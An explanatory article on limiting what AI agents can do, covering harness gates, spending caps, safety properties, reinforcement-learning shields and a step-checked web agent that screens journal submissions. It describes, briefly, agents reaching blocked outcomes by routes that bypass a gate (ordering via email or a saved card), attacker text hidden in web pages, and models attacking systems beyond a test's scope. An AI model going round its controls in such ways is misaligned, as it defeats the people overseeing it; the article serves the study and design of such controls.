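# Limiting what an AI system may do: constrained actions, safety guarantees and earned autonomy

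## Actions, limits and guarantees: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or placing an order, to complete a task that a person has set. One way to make an agent safe is to limit what it can do. Somebody decides beforehand which actions are acceptable in which situations, and a component separate from the model blocks the rest.

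The idea is older than AI agents. Operating systems have restricted what programs can read and write since the 1960s, and many machines have interlocks, devices that make a particular mistake physically impossible. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the example of a jet's reverse thrusters, which engage only once a strain gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. An interlock works whatever the cause of the mistake, which is much of its appeal for AI, where a harmful action might come from a misread instruction, a flaw in training or an attacker's text hidden in a web page. The drawback is that a pilot with a good reason to reverse thrust in the air could not do it.

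### The agent loop and the harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. According to Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, it needs at least two additions to become an agent, a memory that carries information from one call of the model to the next and tools that act on the outside world. Software then runs a loop. It gives the model the task and a record of events so far, and the model returns text proposing an action. The software executes the action and adds the result to the record for the next round.

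*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the amount and vendor from each photo, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, the agent takes that refusal as its next observation and might then ask whether it should look up the expense policy.

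A model's proposed action is only text until an ordinary program turns it into a payment or a deletion, and that program can block it. The program is part of what engineers call the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, websites and databases in which the agent acts. For the purpose of limiting an agent, the harness is everything around the model that controls which actions it can take, what to check and when to ask a person.

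The harness makes a measurable difference. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which the same model solved one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another. They also cite OpenAI's report that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the scope of a test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research set-up. This figure is weak evidence for any particular limit because it is preliminary, comes from the developer, and doesn't separate the effect of enforced limits from that of different instructions.

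### Where a limit can sit

A developer can train a model to avoid certain actions or instruct it not to take them, but neither makes those actions impossible. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that model-level measures shape what an agent tends to do, while boundaries around the agent determine what it can do. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) calls a polite instruction the weakest control.

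The list of tools is a firmer place to set a limit. An agent without a payment tool cannot call one. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the general rule "least privilege": every program should run with only the powers its job requires. But a tool list is coarse. It controls whether the agent can make payments at all, but not how much it can pay or to whom, which most offices would care about more.

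A gate is a component that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before the action takes effect. The permitted actions are those the gate lets through in the present situation, and they can change from step to step. For example, paying an invoice might become permitted only after a manager has signed it. Some gates are short lists of rules. Engineers compute others, called shields, in advance from a formal model of the environment.

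The harness can also let a person decide. Gertler and colleagues describe a research agent that searches and reads web pages automatically but needs its user's approval to sign in, upload a file or submit a form. A known weakness of approval is that people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. Anthropic found this among users of its coding agent, who approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. That figure does not by itself show carelessness, since most of the proposals may have been fine. Anthropic then put the agent in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer with limits on files and network access, and the number of prompts fell by 84 per cent. Fewer actions need approval inside a firm boundary, but some still do, because an agent in a sound sandbox can still delete all the work stored there.

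### A purchasing agent with a spending cap

Suppose an office uses an agent to buy supplies and wants it to buy only what staff have requested. The gate has no access to the requests, so it applies a simpler rule and blocks any single order above a cap. In one week the agent proposes twelve orders. Staff requested ten of them, priced at 15, 20, 40, 60, 90, 120, 180, 350, 600 and 1,400 dollars. Nobody requested the other two, a second projector for 900 dollars and 30 dollars' worth of toner that fits none of the office's printers.

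The gate can go wrong in two ways. A false block is a harmless action that the gate stops. A missed violation is a forbidden action that the gate lets through, in this case an order that nobody requested.

| Cap per order (dollars) | Requested orders that go through | False blocks | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 500 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 of 10 | 5 | 1 |
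| 25 | 2 of 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0 |

Lowering the cap from 500 to 100 dollars blocks three additional useful orders and catches no further mistakes that week. It does limit the worst case, since a mistaken order can now cost at most 100 dollars instead of 500. Whether the lower cap is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes mistakes on orders between 100 and 500 dollars. A cap of zero would prevent every mistaken purchase, but the agent could no longer buy the paper the office needs.

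Price is a poor indicator of whether somebody asked for an order. A gate that could compare each order with a list of staff requests would stop the toner and pass the 1,400-dollar order, so better information can reduce both kinds of error. But *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, points out that whether an action is authorised often depends on where a piece of information came from and what the user intended. A gate that can only allow or refuse will still wrongly allow some actions or wrongly refuse others.

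Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something that should be allowed, and the person who wanted it complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been blocked, which may go unnoticed.

The office could also send orders above the cap to a manager instead of blocking them, which turns a false block into a delay. The manager would see three orders that week with a 500-dollar cap and six with a 100-dollar cap. The 30-dollar toner would not reach the manager under either cap.

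### Specifications and safety properties

A specification is a precise written statement of what counts as safe, such as "No order exceeds 500 dollars, tax and delivery included." "Spend sensibly" is too vague to be one. Because the 500-dollar rule is precise, it is easier to see what it leaves out. An agent could obey it and still make the 1,400-dollar purchase by splitting it into three orders of about 467 dollars. The office could close that gap with a limit on total spending per week, provided that the gate keeps a running total.

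Both limits are safety properties, in the sense that *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made precise. The paper treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property *P* as the set of acceptable sequences. *P* is a safety property if every σ outside *P* has some finite opening stretch that no continuation can turn into a run in *P*. Informally, a "bad thing" happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later can undo it. For the weekly limit, this happens when an order takes the total past the limit.

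A rule that something must eventually happen has a different structure. "The office eventually gets its paper" is a liveness property: however long the shelf has stood empty, the paper might still come tomorrow. Formally, every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that lands in *P*, so no one can ever point to the moment of violation. (Add a deadline of three days and the rule becomes a safety property, because on the fourth day the failure is a fact. But refusing orders will not help anyone meet it, and which rules a gate can enforce by refusing is a question with a theory of its own.)

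Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. People nearly always want both from an agent: it should do the job and do nothing forbidden along the way. A gate that refuses every order never exceeds the spending limit, but it also buys nothing, and counting violations alone would give it a perfect score. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) therefore use safe success as their main measure in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. Safe success is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule.

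### Three meanings of "guaranteed safe"

In the strongest sense, a guarantee means that no violation is possible if the stated assumptions hold. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe such a guarantee as a formal proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs, relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions change the environment. (They use "safety" more loosely than Alpern and Schneider, to mean whichever requirements matter most.) The proof is easy for the spending cap, since the gate only has to compare two numbers. But the guarantee depends on the assumptions, and the proof does not cover a listed price that leaves out delivery or a 40-dollar subscription that renews every month. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions with a formally verified core, explicitly lists its assumptions: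 tools do only what they declare, nobody tampers with the monitor, and calls run one at a time. The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that somebody forgot to write.

A weaker guarantee is a proven bound on the probability of a violation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes such a scheme. Nobody knows the true theory of how the environment behaves, so the scheme uses the theories that fit the data to estimate an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm. A checker blocks the action if the bound is too high. The bound may be wrong if every theory under consideration is badly wrong.

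A bound on the risk of each action becomes weaker when applied to many actions. If each action has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the bound over 1,000 actions is only 1 in 10. Redundancy can reduce the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two components which each fail at most once in *n* cases fail together at most once in *n*² cases. If *n* is 1,000, that is one in a million. But this calculation requires the failures to be independent, and two checkers that miss the same problems may do no better together than one alone.

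In its loosest use, "guaranteed" means that testers saw few or no violations. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the usual statistical rule, no failures in *n* independent trials supports only a rate below about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, or three per million miles in this example. Even that bound holds only while driving conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to look for. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

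Proofs and probability bounds are only as good as their assumptions. A proof states its assumptions, so people can dispute them. Test records rest on assumptions too, but these are usually unstated. Proofs about agents built on language models are still limited in scope. Dantas and colleagues found no system with a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task, and the guarantees of runtime monitors covered single steps or short sequences of steps.

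### Every route must pass through the gate

Nearly every guarantee about a gate assumes that the agent has no way around it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They pictured a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door; this protection works only if the door is the only way in.

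Suppose the gate checks every call the purchasing agent makes to the payment tool, but the agent also has email. It emails a furniture supplier to ask for forty chairs and an invoice. The office now owes the money, but the cap never applied because the agent made no payment call. The agent could also pay through a browser with a saved credit card. The proof that the gate blocks every payment call above 500 dollars is still correct, but it doesn't cover these routes. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a narrow focus on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole".

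One response is to place the gate at a lower level of the system. As *Kairos* points out, a gate on tool calls receives only the actions that the agent declares, and a tool may run a script that does much more. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a gate that intercepts system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, so that an operation the gate denies never takes effect. A gate at this level covers more of the ways an agent can act, but each request reveals less about what the agent is doing, since an order for chairs and a question about chairs can look much alike as network traffic. *AgentBouncer* therefore passes requests that its fixed rules do not cover to a second language model, which judges from the task whether they are necessary and safe. The gate firmly enforces the decisions on those requests, but the decisions are a model's opinion. The system also reuses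 earlier decisions for the rest of the run. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to examine this kind of shortcut sceptically, because permissions may have changed since the original decision.

### Automation and human control

Engineers considered how much a machine should do without asking long before language models existed. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation, described in the blog post *Sheridan’s levels of autonomy*. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

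Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, so he puts automation and control on separate axes. A piano is high on control and low on automation, while an airbag is the reverse because there is no time to consult anyone. For complex tasks, he wants designers to aim high on both. He offers examples and design advice rather than measurements, but the purchasing agent supports his point. With a 500-dollar cap and a manager's approval required above it, the agent works at level 7 for printer paper and level 5 for a laptop, so no single level describes it. By setting the cap, the manager controls many orders without looking at each one. This works only if the cap covers every way the agent can place an order and the manager reads the requests that arrive. A manager who approves everything has moved the agent up the scale without deciding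 to. Deliberately raising the cap in steps, as the agent builds a record of reliable orders, is a small example of earned autonomy.

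## A shield for a learning agent: the water tank

The purchasing agent's gate could judge each order on its own, because an order above the cap breaks the rule at once. A gate on a machine often has to act earlier, while a violation can still be avoided. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a gate that blocked only the last metre of driving would be useless. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a gate that steps in early enough, and applied it to agents that learn by trial and error.

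### Why trial and error is dangerous

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many rounds, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible.

The agent starts without knowing what its actions do, so it has to try them, including the harmful ones. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by some of the people who developed the method, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that an agent may still choose unsafe actions after training, when it is only using what it has learned. A designer can subtract reward for every accident, but then the agent needs accidents to learn from, and it may accept an occasional one if the rest of the route earns enough reward. Outside a simulator, a crash can destroy equipment instead of just forcing a restart.

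A shield restricts the agent's actions without changing its reward. The designer writes down what must never happen, and the agent remains free to learn everything else.

### Building the shield, step by step

The main example in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and when it is closed, none do. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows exactly, which gives the agent something to learn. The agent controls only the valve. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and after opening or closing the valve it must wait at least three seconds before switching it again, to limit wear.

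The first step is to write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every moment from now on", and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later.

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for the two seconds after that. The fourth does the same for opening. All four lines are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A standard algorithm turns them into an automaton, a diagram with finitely many states that record whatever the rules depend on, such as how long the valve has been open. Breaking any rule leads to an error state.

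The abstraction is a second automaton that describes how the tank can behave. Each second, the level rises by between 0 and 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by between 0 and 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction ignores the temperature and the energy bill, and it contains no probabilities. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes every course of events the real tank can produce, but it may also include some that never happen.

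The third step treats the two automata together as a game. One player sets the valve. The opponent represents the environment and picks any change in water level that the abstraction allows. The valve player wins by never reaching the error state. A strategy that beats a hostile opponent also works in a real tank, where changes in level aren't chosen to cause an error. The game has 602 states, which fits six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds) times a hundred levels, plus two states where the game is already decided.

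A program then works backwards from the error state. It first marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into the error state in one step, whatever the valve player does. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe region. In each of them, the valve player has at least one action that keeps the game inside the region however the opponent replies, so it can follow the rules forever.

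The last step is simple. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to stay inside the safe region.

### The tank near full and near empty

The tank is small enough to do this by hand, with the level in whole litres. Suppose the valve opened two seconds ago and must stay open for one more. If the tank now holds 98 litres, another 2 may come in and reach the limit. Closing the valve would break the three-second rule, so the valve player has no safe move and the state is dangerous. With two seconds still to go, 96 litres is dangerous for the same reason. Opening the valve at 94 litres is also dangerous, because the level may rise to 96, 98 and then 100 before the valve may close. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level rises to at most 95, 97 and then 99, and the valve may then close.

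If the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 95 litres, no rule is broken at first. The tank holds at most 97 litres after one second and at most 99 after two. In the third second it may reach 101 and overflow, and once the valve is open, no action that the rules allow can prevent this. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 95 litres.

Closing the valve is risky when the water is low, because the tank then gets no inflow for three seconds and may lose up to 3 litres. If it starts with 4 litres, at least 1 remains, but if it starts with 3, it may run dry. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same two thresholds for their computed shield. It prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres and, when the water is low, keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

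The table extends the calculation to every level, for a valve that has held its setting for three seconds and is free to move.

| Level (litres) | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | must open | must stay open |
| 2–3 | may open or stay closed | must stay open |
| 4–93 | may open or stay closed | may close or stay open |
| 94–97 | must stay closed | may close or stay open |
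| 98–99 | must stay closed | must close |

At most levels the shield does nothing, and the agent can experiment with the heater's energy use as it likes.

An open valve can always keep a low tank from running dry because at least 1 litre flows in each second and at most 1 flows out. If 1.5 litres could flow out each second, the opponent could drain the tank even with the valve open. The safe region would then be empty, and no shield could enforce the rules.

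### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the list contains only "stay closed". A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones with safe ones. If the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed.

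The list leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. Correction works with almost any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished learning and does not detect the shield. When the shield replaces "open" with "stay closed" during learning, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose. The designer can either penalize the rejected choice or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If the rejected choice gets the credit, the agent may go on proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because they earn the same reward as the safe replacements. If it gets a penalty, the agent may still propose them, since nothing guarantees that the penalty removes them from the final policy. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training in both cases.

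In another refinement, the agent submits a list of actions ranked by preference. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and substitutes its own only if all of them are unsafe.

Both kinds of shield have minimal interference, meaning they block an action only when they have to. For any blocked action, the proof constructs an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which the action leads to a violation with nonzero probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail in at least one environment that the designer had said was possible.

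The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. When the tank holds 95 litres, someone may be running a hot tap, so that opening the valve would not raise the level. The shield still blocks the opening, because the abstraction does not predict tap use. Only a more detailed abstraction could avoid this false block.

### What happened in the experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In the simplest, a robot moved around a grid and had to visit coloured regions in a set order. One grid, 9 squares by 9, contained bombs on which the robot was not allowed to stay for more than two consecutive steps. Another, 15 by 9, contained a moving opponent to avoid. Only the unshielded robots accumulated negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it ranked three actions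 and received no penalty for rejected ones. On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top reward, which is some evidence against relying on penalties alone.

In the second setting, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, whereas the car with a shield and no penalties never crashed and learned faster.

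The third was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The shielded agent scored about as well as an unshielded one and broke neither rule. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield all reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner.

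Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four settings and learned better in most of them, probably because they spent less time on crashes and restarts. However, the settings were favourable. All were simulations, and in the grids the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment. In *Seaquest*, the agent worked from screen images, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them.

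Könighofer and colleagues are more cautious in their review. They say shields often speed up learning but can also slow it down, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent learn its task.

### Who supplies the abstraction?

The main objection to shielding is that somebody has to know in advance how the environment can behave. If the tank's inflow could in fact reach 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5, and the safety proof would not apply. An engineer who is unsure can assume a higher maximum, such as 5 litres a second. The shield would then forbid opening the valve above 84 litres, which is safer but leaves the agent less room to save energy.

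If the tank behaves in a way that the abstraction excludes, the shield stops restricting the agent. The valve player automatically wins the game at that point, because no player can plan for moves outside the rules, and every action from then on counts as safe. A designer would want an alarm or a fallback when this happens, since the shield's model has failed. For states outside the safe region, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action such as braking or landing.

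Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, nobody can say which actions are allowed without knowing something about how it does. They add that the model can be coarse, since it needs to include only what is relevant to the rule, and that the better learning in their experiments justified the effort. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute.

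In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) object to the human work that models and formal rules require, and to a computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables. For example, if each moving object can be in any of 100 places, four objects have 100 million combined positions. They propose instead that the user list actions that are unsafe or pointless in certain kinds of state, which requires no model. The agent then generalises from these during learning.

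But their method assumes that an unsafe action ends the attempt immediately with the lowest possible reward. Opening the valve at 95 litres doesn't do that. To put it on the list, the user would have to work out that it leads to trouble three seconds later, which is what the game calculates. So Alshiekh and colleagues are right in principle that the knowledge has to come from somewhere. But their reply does not show that people can supply that knowledge for complicated environments, and doing so is hardest for proposals that need a model of the real world.

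### When no action is entirely safe

This kind of shield treats every possible event as if it were going to happen. A drone in gusty wind may then have no permitted action, because any movement carries some small risk of a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the hostile opponent with probabilities. Its model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

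For each action *a*, a program computes a risk *r*(*a*), the probability of a violation if the agent takes *a* and then makes the safest possible choices. The shield permits *a* if δ · *r*(*a*) ≤ *r*\*, where *r*\* is the risk of the safest action and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. If the safest action has a risk of 2 per cent and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 4 per cent. It permits only the safest action when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0.

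Because the shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest one available, it always permits at least one action. In a bad situation, however, it can permit very risky actions. If the safest action has a risk of 40 per cent, the same δ permits one with a risk of 80 per cent. A fixed limit on risk would rule that out, but it might leave the agent with no permitted action.

A fixed limit has its own weakness, because the shield judges each action on the assumption that the agent will make the safest possible choices afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes four steps and must keep its total risk of disaster to 10 per cent. At each step it can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The shield permits B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. If the agent survives, the shield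 permits B at each later step for the same reason. The shield therefore allows the agent to choose B every time, which gives a 34 per cent chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴).

The shield could instead track the risks already taken, but such schemes are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious, since they restrict the agent because of past risks even when those risks caused no harm. Banning B would work in this example, but in others a similar ban would leave no permitted action. Researchers are still working on shields that guarantee a limit on total risk, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) is one example of this work.

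Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. They learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, and limited the shield's calculations to the next ten steps. Shields that use probabilities usually need such a limit, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step makes a violation almost certain. They could also leave the remaining dots out of the shield's model, since dots do not affect safety, which reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

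On the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 4 per cent of its training games without the shield and 84 per cent with it. With two ghosts the figures were 4 and 40 per cent, and with three they were 1 and 7 per cent. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game, though the shielded one scored much higher. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not far enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

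It can be useful for a shield to allow some risk. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivered packages among buildings in wind that could push it off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk within twenty steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. Drones with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than drones with the no-risk shield or no shield, but they collided more often than those with the no-risk shield.

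### Computing the shield while the agent runs

The shield for the largest PAC-MAN maze took about six hours to compute, because the program had to analyse every relevant situation in advance, including many that the player would never meet. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that does this analysis during the run instead. A robot travelling along a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end. While it travels, a program works out which situations it could face there, given what the other robots might do, and computes the risk of each available choice.

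They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which each snake hunts for apples and loses if it collides. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation finished within a second. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, and at 20 steps the slowest computations took about three seconds. With a horizon of 15, the shielded snake never lost a game through a collision. After training it won about 96 per cent of its games, compared with about 54 per cent for an unshielded snake.

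An online shield can handle environments that change or are too large to analyse in full. It still needs a model of how the other players behave, and it must finish its calculations before the next decision. With factory robots whose tasks take minutes, it would have time to look further ahead than it can in a game.

### Why few people use shields

Nine years after the work on the water tank, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the theory of shielding is well developed but few reinforcement learning researchers apply it. One reason they give is that the only tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments, their own program Tempest, was difficult to use. People had to run it from a command line and then write code to connect its output to their learning system. The other reason is that somebody has to write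 the model in a specialised language and decide what it can safely leave out, which most people who train agents have never learned to do.

Their new toolkit, TempestPy, largely removes the first obstacle. A user supplies a model, a rule and a limit on risk, and the toolkit computes the shield and attaches it to a standard training program. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

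Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate shielding on two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each set-up. In one, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. With a shield set to a risk limit of 1 or 0.1 per cent, the agent earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, so judging its safety by reward alone would have been misleading. In the other world, the agent has to avoid a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent learned to do this and reach its goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary.

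The second obstacle remains for nearly everything outside such grid worlds. The toolkit can generate a model of a grid world automatically because the grid world is a program with known rules. For a warehouse robot, a person would still have to write both the model and a translation from the robot's sensor readings into the model's states, and a mistake in either could invalidate the guarantee. The toolkit also lists every state of the model, which limits it to small models. Designers of gates for language-model agents rarely have any such model, so they tend to rely on written rules instead.

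Other researchers want to learn the model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This would save much of the work of writing the model, but it brings back part of the original problem, because the data have to show what happens near the dangerous states. Until somebody has collected those data, the shield has no sound basis for deciding which actions to block.

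## A web agent confined to small, checked steps

Nobody has a formal model of how a journal's website behaves, so an agent that works through a web browser cannot have a shield like the one for the water tank. Its designer can still limit it by dividing the task into very small steps and checking the page before and after each one. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) describes such a system, which screens new submissions to the Journal of AI Research (JAIR). LEASH stands for Logical Enforcement and Alignment of Safety Harnesses.

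### A broad goal and a privileged account

Before JAIR sends a paper to reviewers, someone checks by hand that it meets a few basic requirements. The submission must include a PDF that follows the journal's template. The authors named in the PDF must match the contributors entered on the website, in the same order. The authors must also have answered three questions about the work. Checking all this is tedious, but it would be hard to automate with ordinary software, mainly because it is difficult to write code that decides whether a page looks right.

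People usually give such a job to a web agent by describing all of it in one prompt and letting the agent work out the clicks. But the agent has to log in with an account that can also reject papers. An agent may do something with serious consequences that nobody intended, such as clicking "Reject" while looking for a PDF. Michelson and colleagues call this the "Don't Press the Red Button" problem. A mistaken rejection might not stand out among the many intended ones. JAIR's statistics page, *transparent publishing* (2026), gives the chance of acceptance as 10.6 per cent overall and 56.3 per cent for papers that escape summary rejection, which implies that editors summarily reject about four in five papers.

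Michelson and colleagues address this by giving the model less to decide. They regard a prompt as a specification and the agent's steps as its implementation, so a narrower specification leaves the agent less room to improvise. Small steps also make it easier to log exactly where something went wrong.

### How a LEASH program is built

A LEASH program consists of a goal, a state and a sequence of statements. The state records what the program has found so far, for example that a paper has no PDF. The grammar allows four kinds of statement:

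- small task: check, action, check
- conditional: IF condition THEN sequence, with an optional ELSE
- loop: FOR EACH item IN collection DO sequence
- state update: variable ← value

The pattern of check, action and check comes from robotics, and Michelson and colleagues count shielding among its relatives. This is how the program logs in and finds the current submissions:

| Check before | Action | Check after |
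|---|---|---|
| None (start) | Go to the login address | The browser is at that address |
| Find the username field | Type the username | The field contains the username |
| Find the password field | Type the password | The field contains the password |
| Find the "Login" button | Click it | The button has gone |
| Find the "All Active" tab | Click it | The browser is on that tab |

The program then saves the links behind the "View" buttons and checks a shared spreadsheet to find the papers it still has to assess. A second program loops over those papers. For each one, it opens the submission page, downloads the PDF, compares it with a reference PDF, reads the answers to the three questions and compares the two lists of authors. It writes its verdict and reasons in the spreadsheet. A person confirms the verdict and either rejects the paper or sends it to reviewers.

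LEASH uses a language model for each step. To enter a username, for example, a tool called Stagehand reduces the page to a list of labels, roles and text, the model picks the entry that looks like the username field, and Stagehand translates the choice back into an element of the page. This can still work after a redesign, whereas a conventional script that sends the username and password straight to the server would break if the site's designers renamed the form's fields. However, the model occasionally fails to find a button that a script would have found.

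### When a check fails

If the agent is on the wrong page, the first check finds no username field and the agent types nothing. If it types the username into the password box, the second check should find the username box still empty. In both cases the program stops and waits for the next run. Michelson and colleagues report that the agent most often fails because it can't find the right part of a page, and next most often because it doesn't reach the right page. They report that it detects these failures and exits. They would like later versions to revise a failed step automatically, which would avoid some delays but give the model more freedom to improvise.

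Stopping is valuable because continuing may cause an error that nobody notices. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes clean failures, in which an action does not take effect and the agent can try again, from silent failures, in which it takes effect in the wrong place without an error message. Althoubi tested ways of applying an agent's edits to program files. Edits that gave the line numbers to replace silently corrupted 99.1 per cent of files that had since shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently corrupted a file, because they failed to apply when the text did not match.

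Only the check before an action can prevent a mistake. The check afterwards detects a mistake already made, which is good enough if the agent types a username in the wrong box, since it has not yet submitted anything. But if the agent clicked "Reject" by mistake, the second check would find the wrong page only after the paper had been rejected. For steps that nobody can undo, only the first check offers protection.

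### Results on live submissions

The agent, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 models, has run on JAIR's live site since 19 October 2025. By 3 November it had made 91 decisions. People then checked them and found nine wrong, so 90.11 per cent were correct.

| Agent's verdict | Papers | Wrong | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for review | 33 | 1 | 96.97 |
| Author lists do not match | 17 | 2 | 88.24 |
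| No PDF | 19 | 0 | 100.00 |
| Wrong format | 26 | 4 | 84.62 |
| Questions not answered | 16 | 3 | 81.25 |

A paper can have several faults, so the rows overlap. The percentages measure precision, the share of verdicts of each kind that were right. They don't measure how many formatting faults the agent missed in papers it flagged for something else. The samples are also small. With 82 correct decisions out of 91, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 82 and 95 per cent, and a perfect score on 19 papers is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15 per cent.

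Only one of the 33 papers the agent passed should have failed. The other eight mistakes were among the 58 papers it flagged, about one in seven of them. An editor who acted on the flags without checking them would have complained to some authors about faults their papers did not have.

The agent checks formatting and authors by reading only the first page of each PDF, to save time and money, and this caused many of its errors in those checks. Some resubmitted papers opened with an explanation of what had changed, so the agent found neither the expected layout nor a list of authors.

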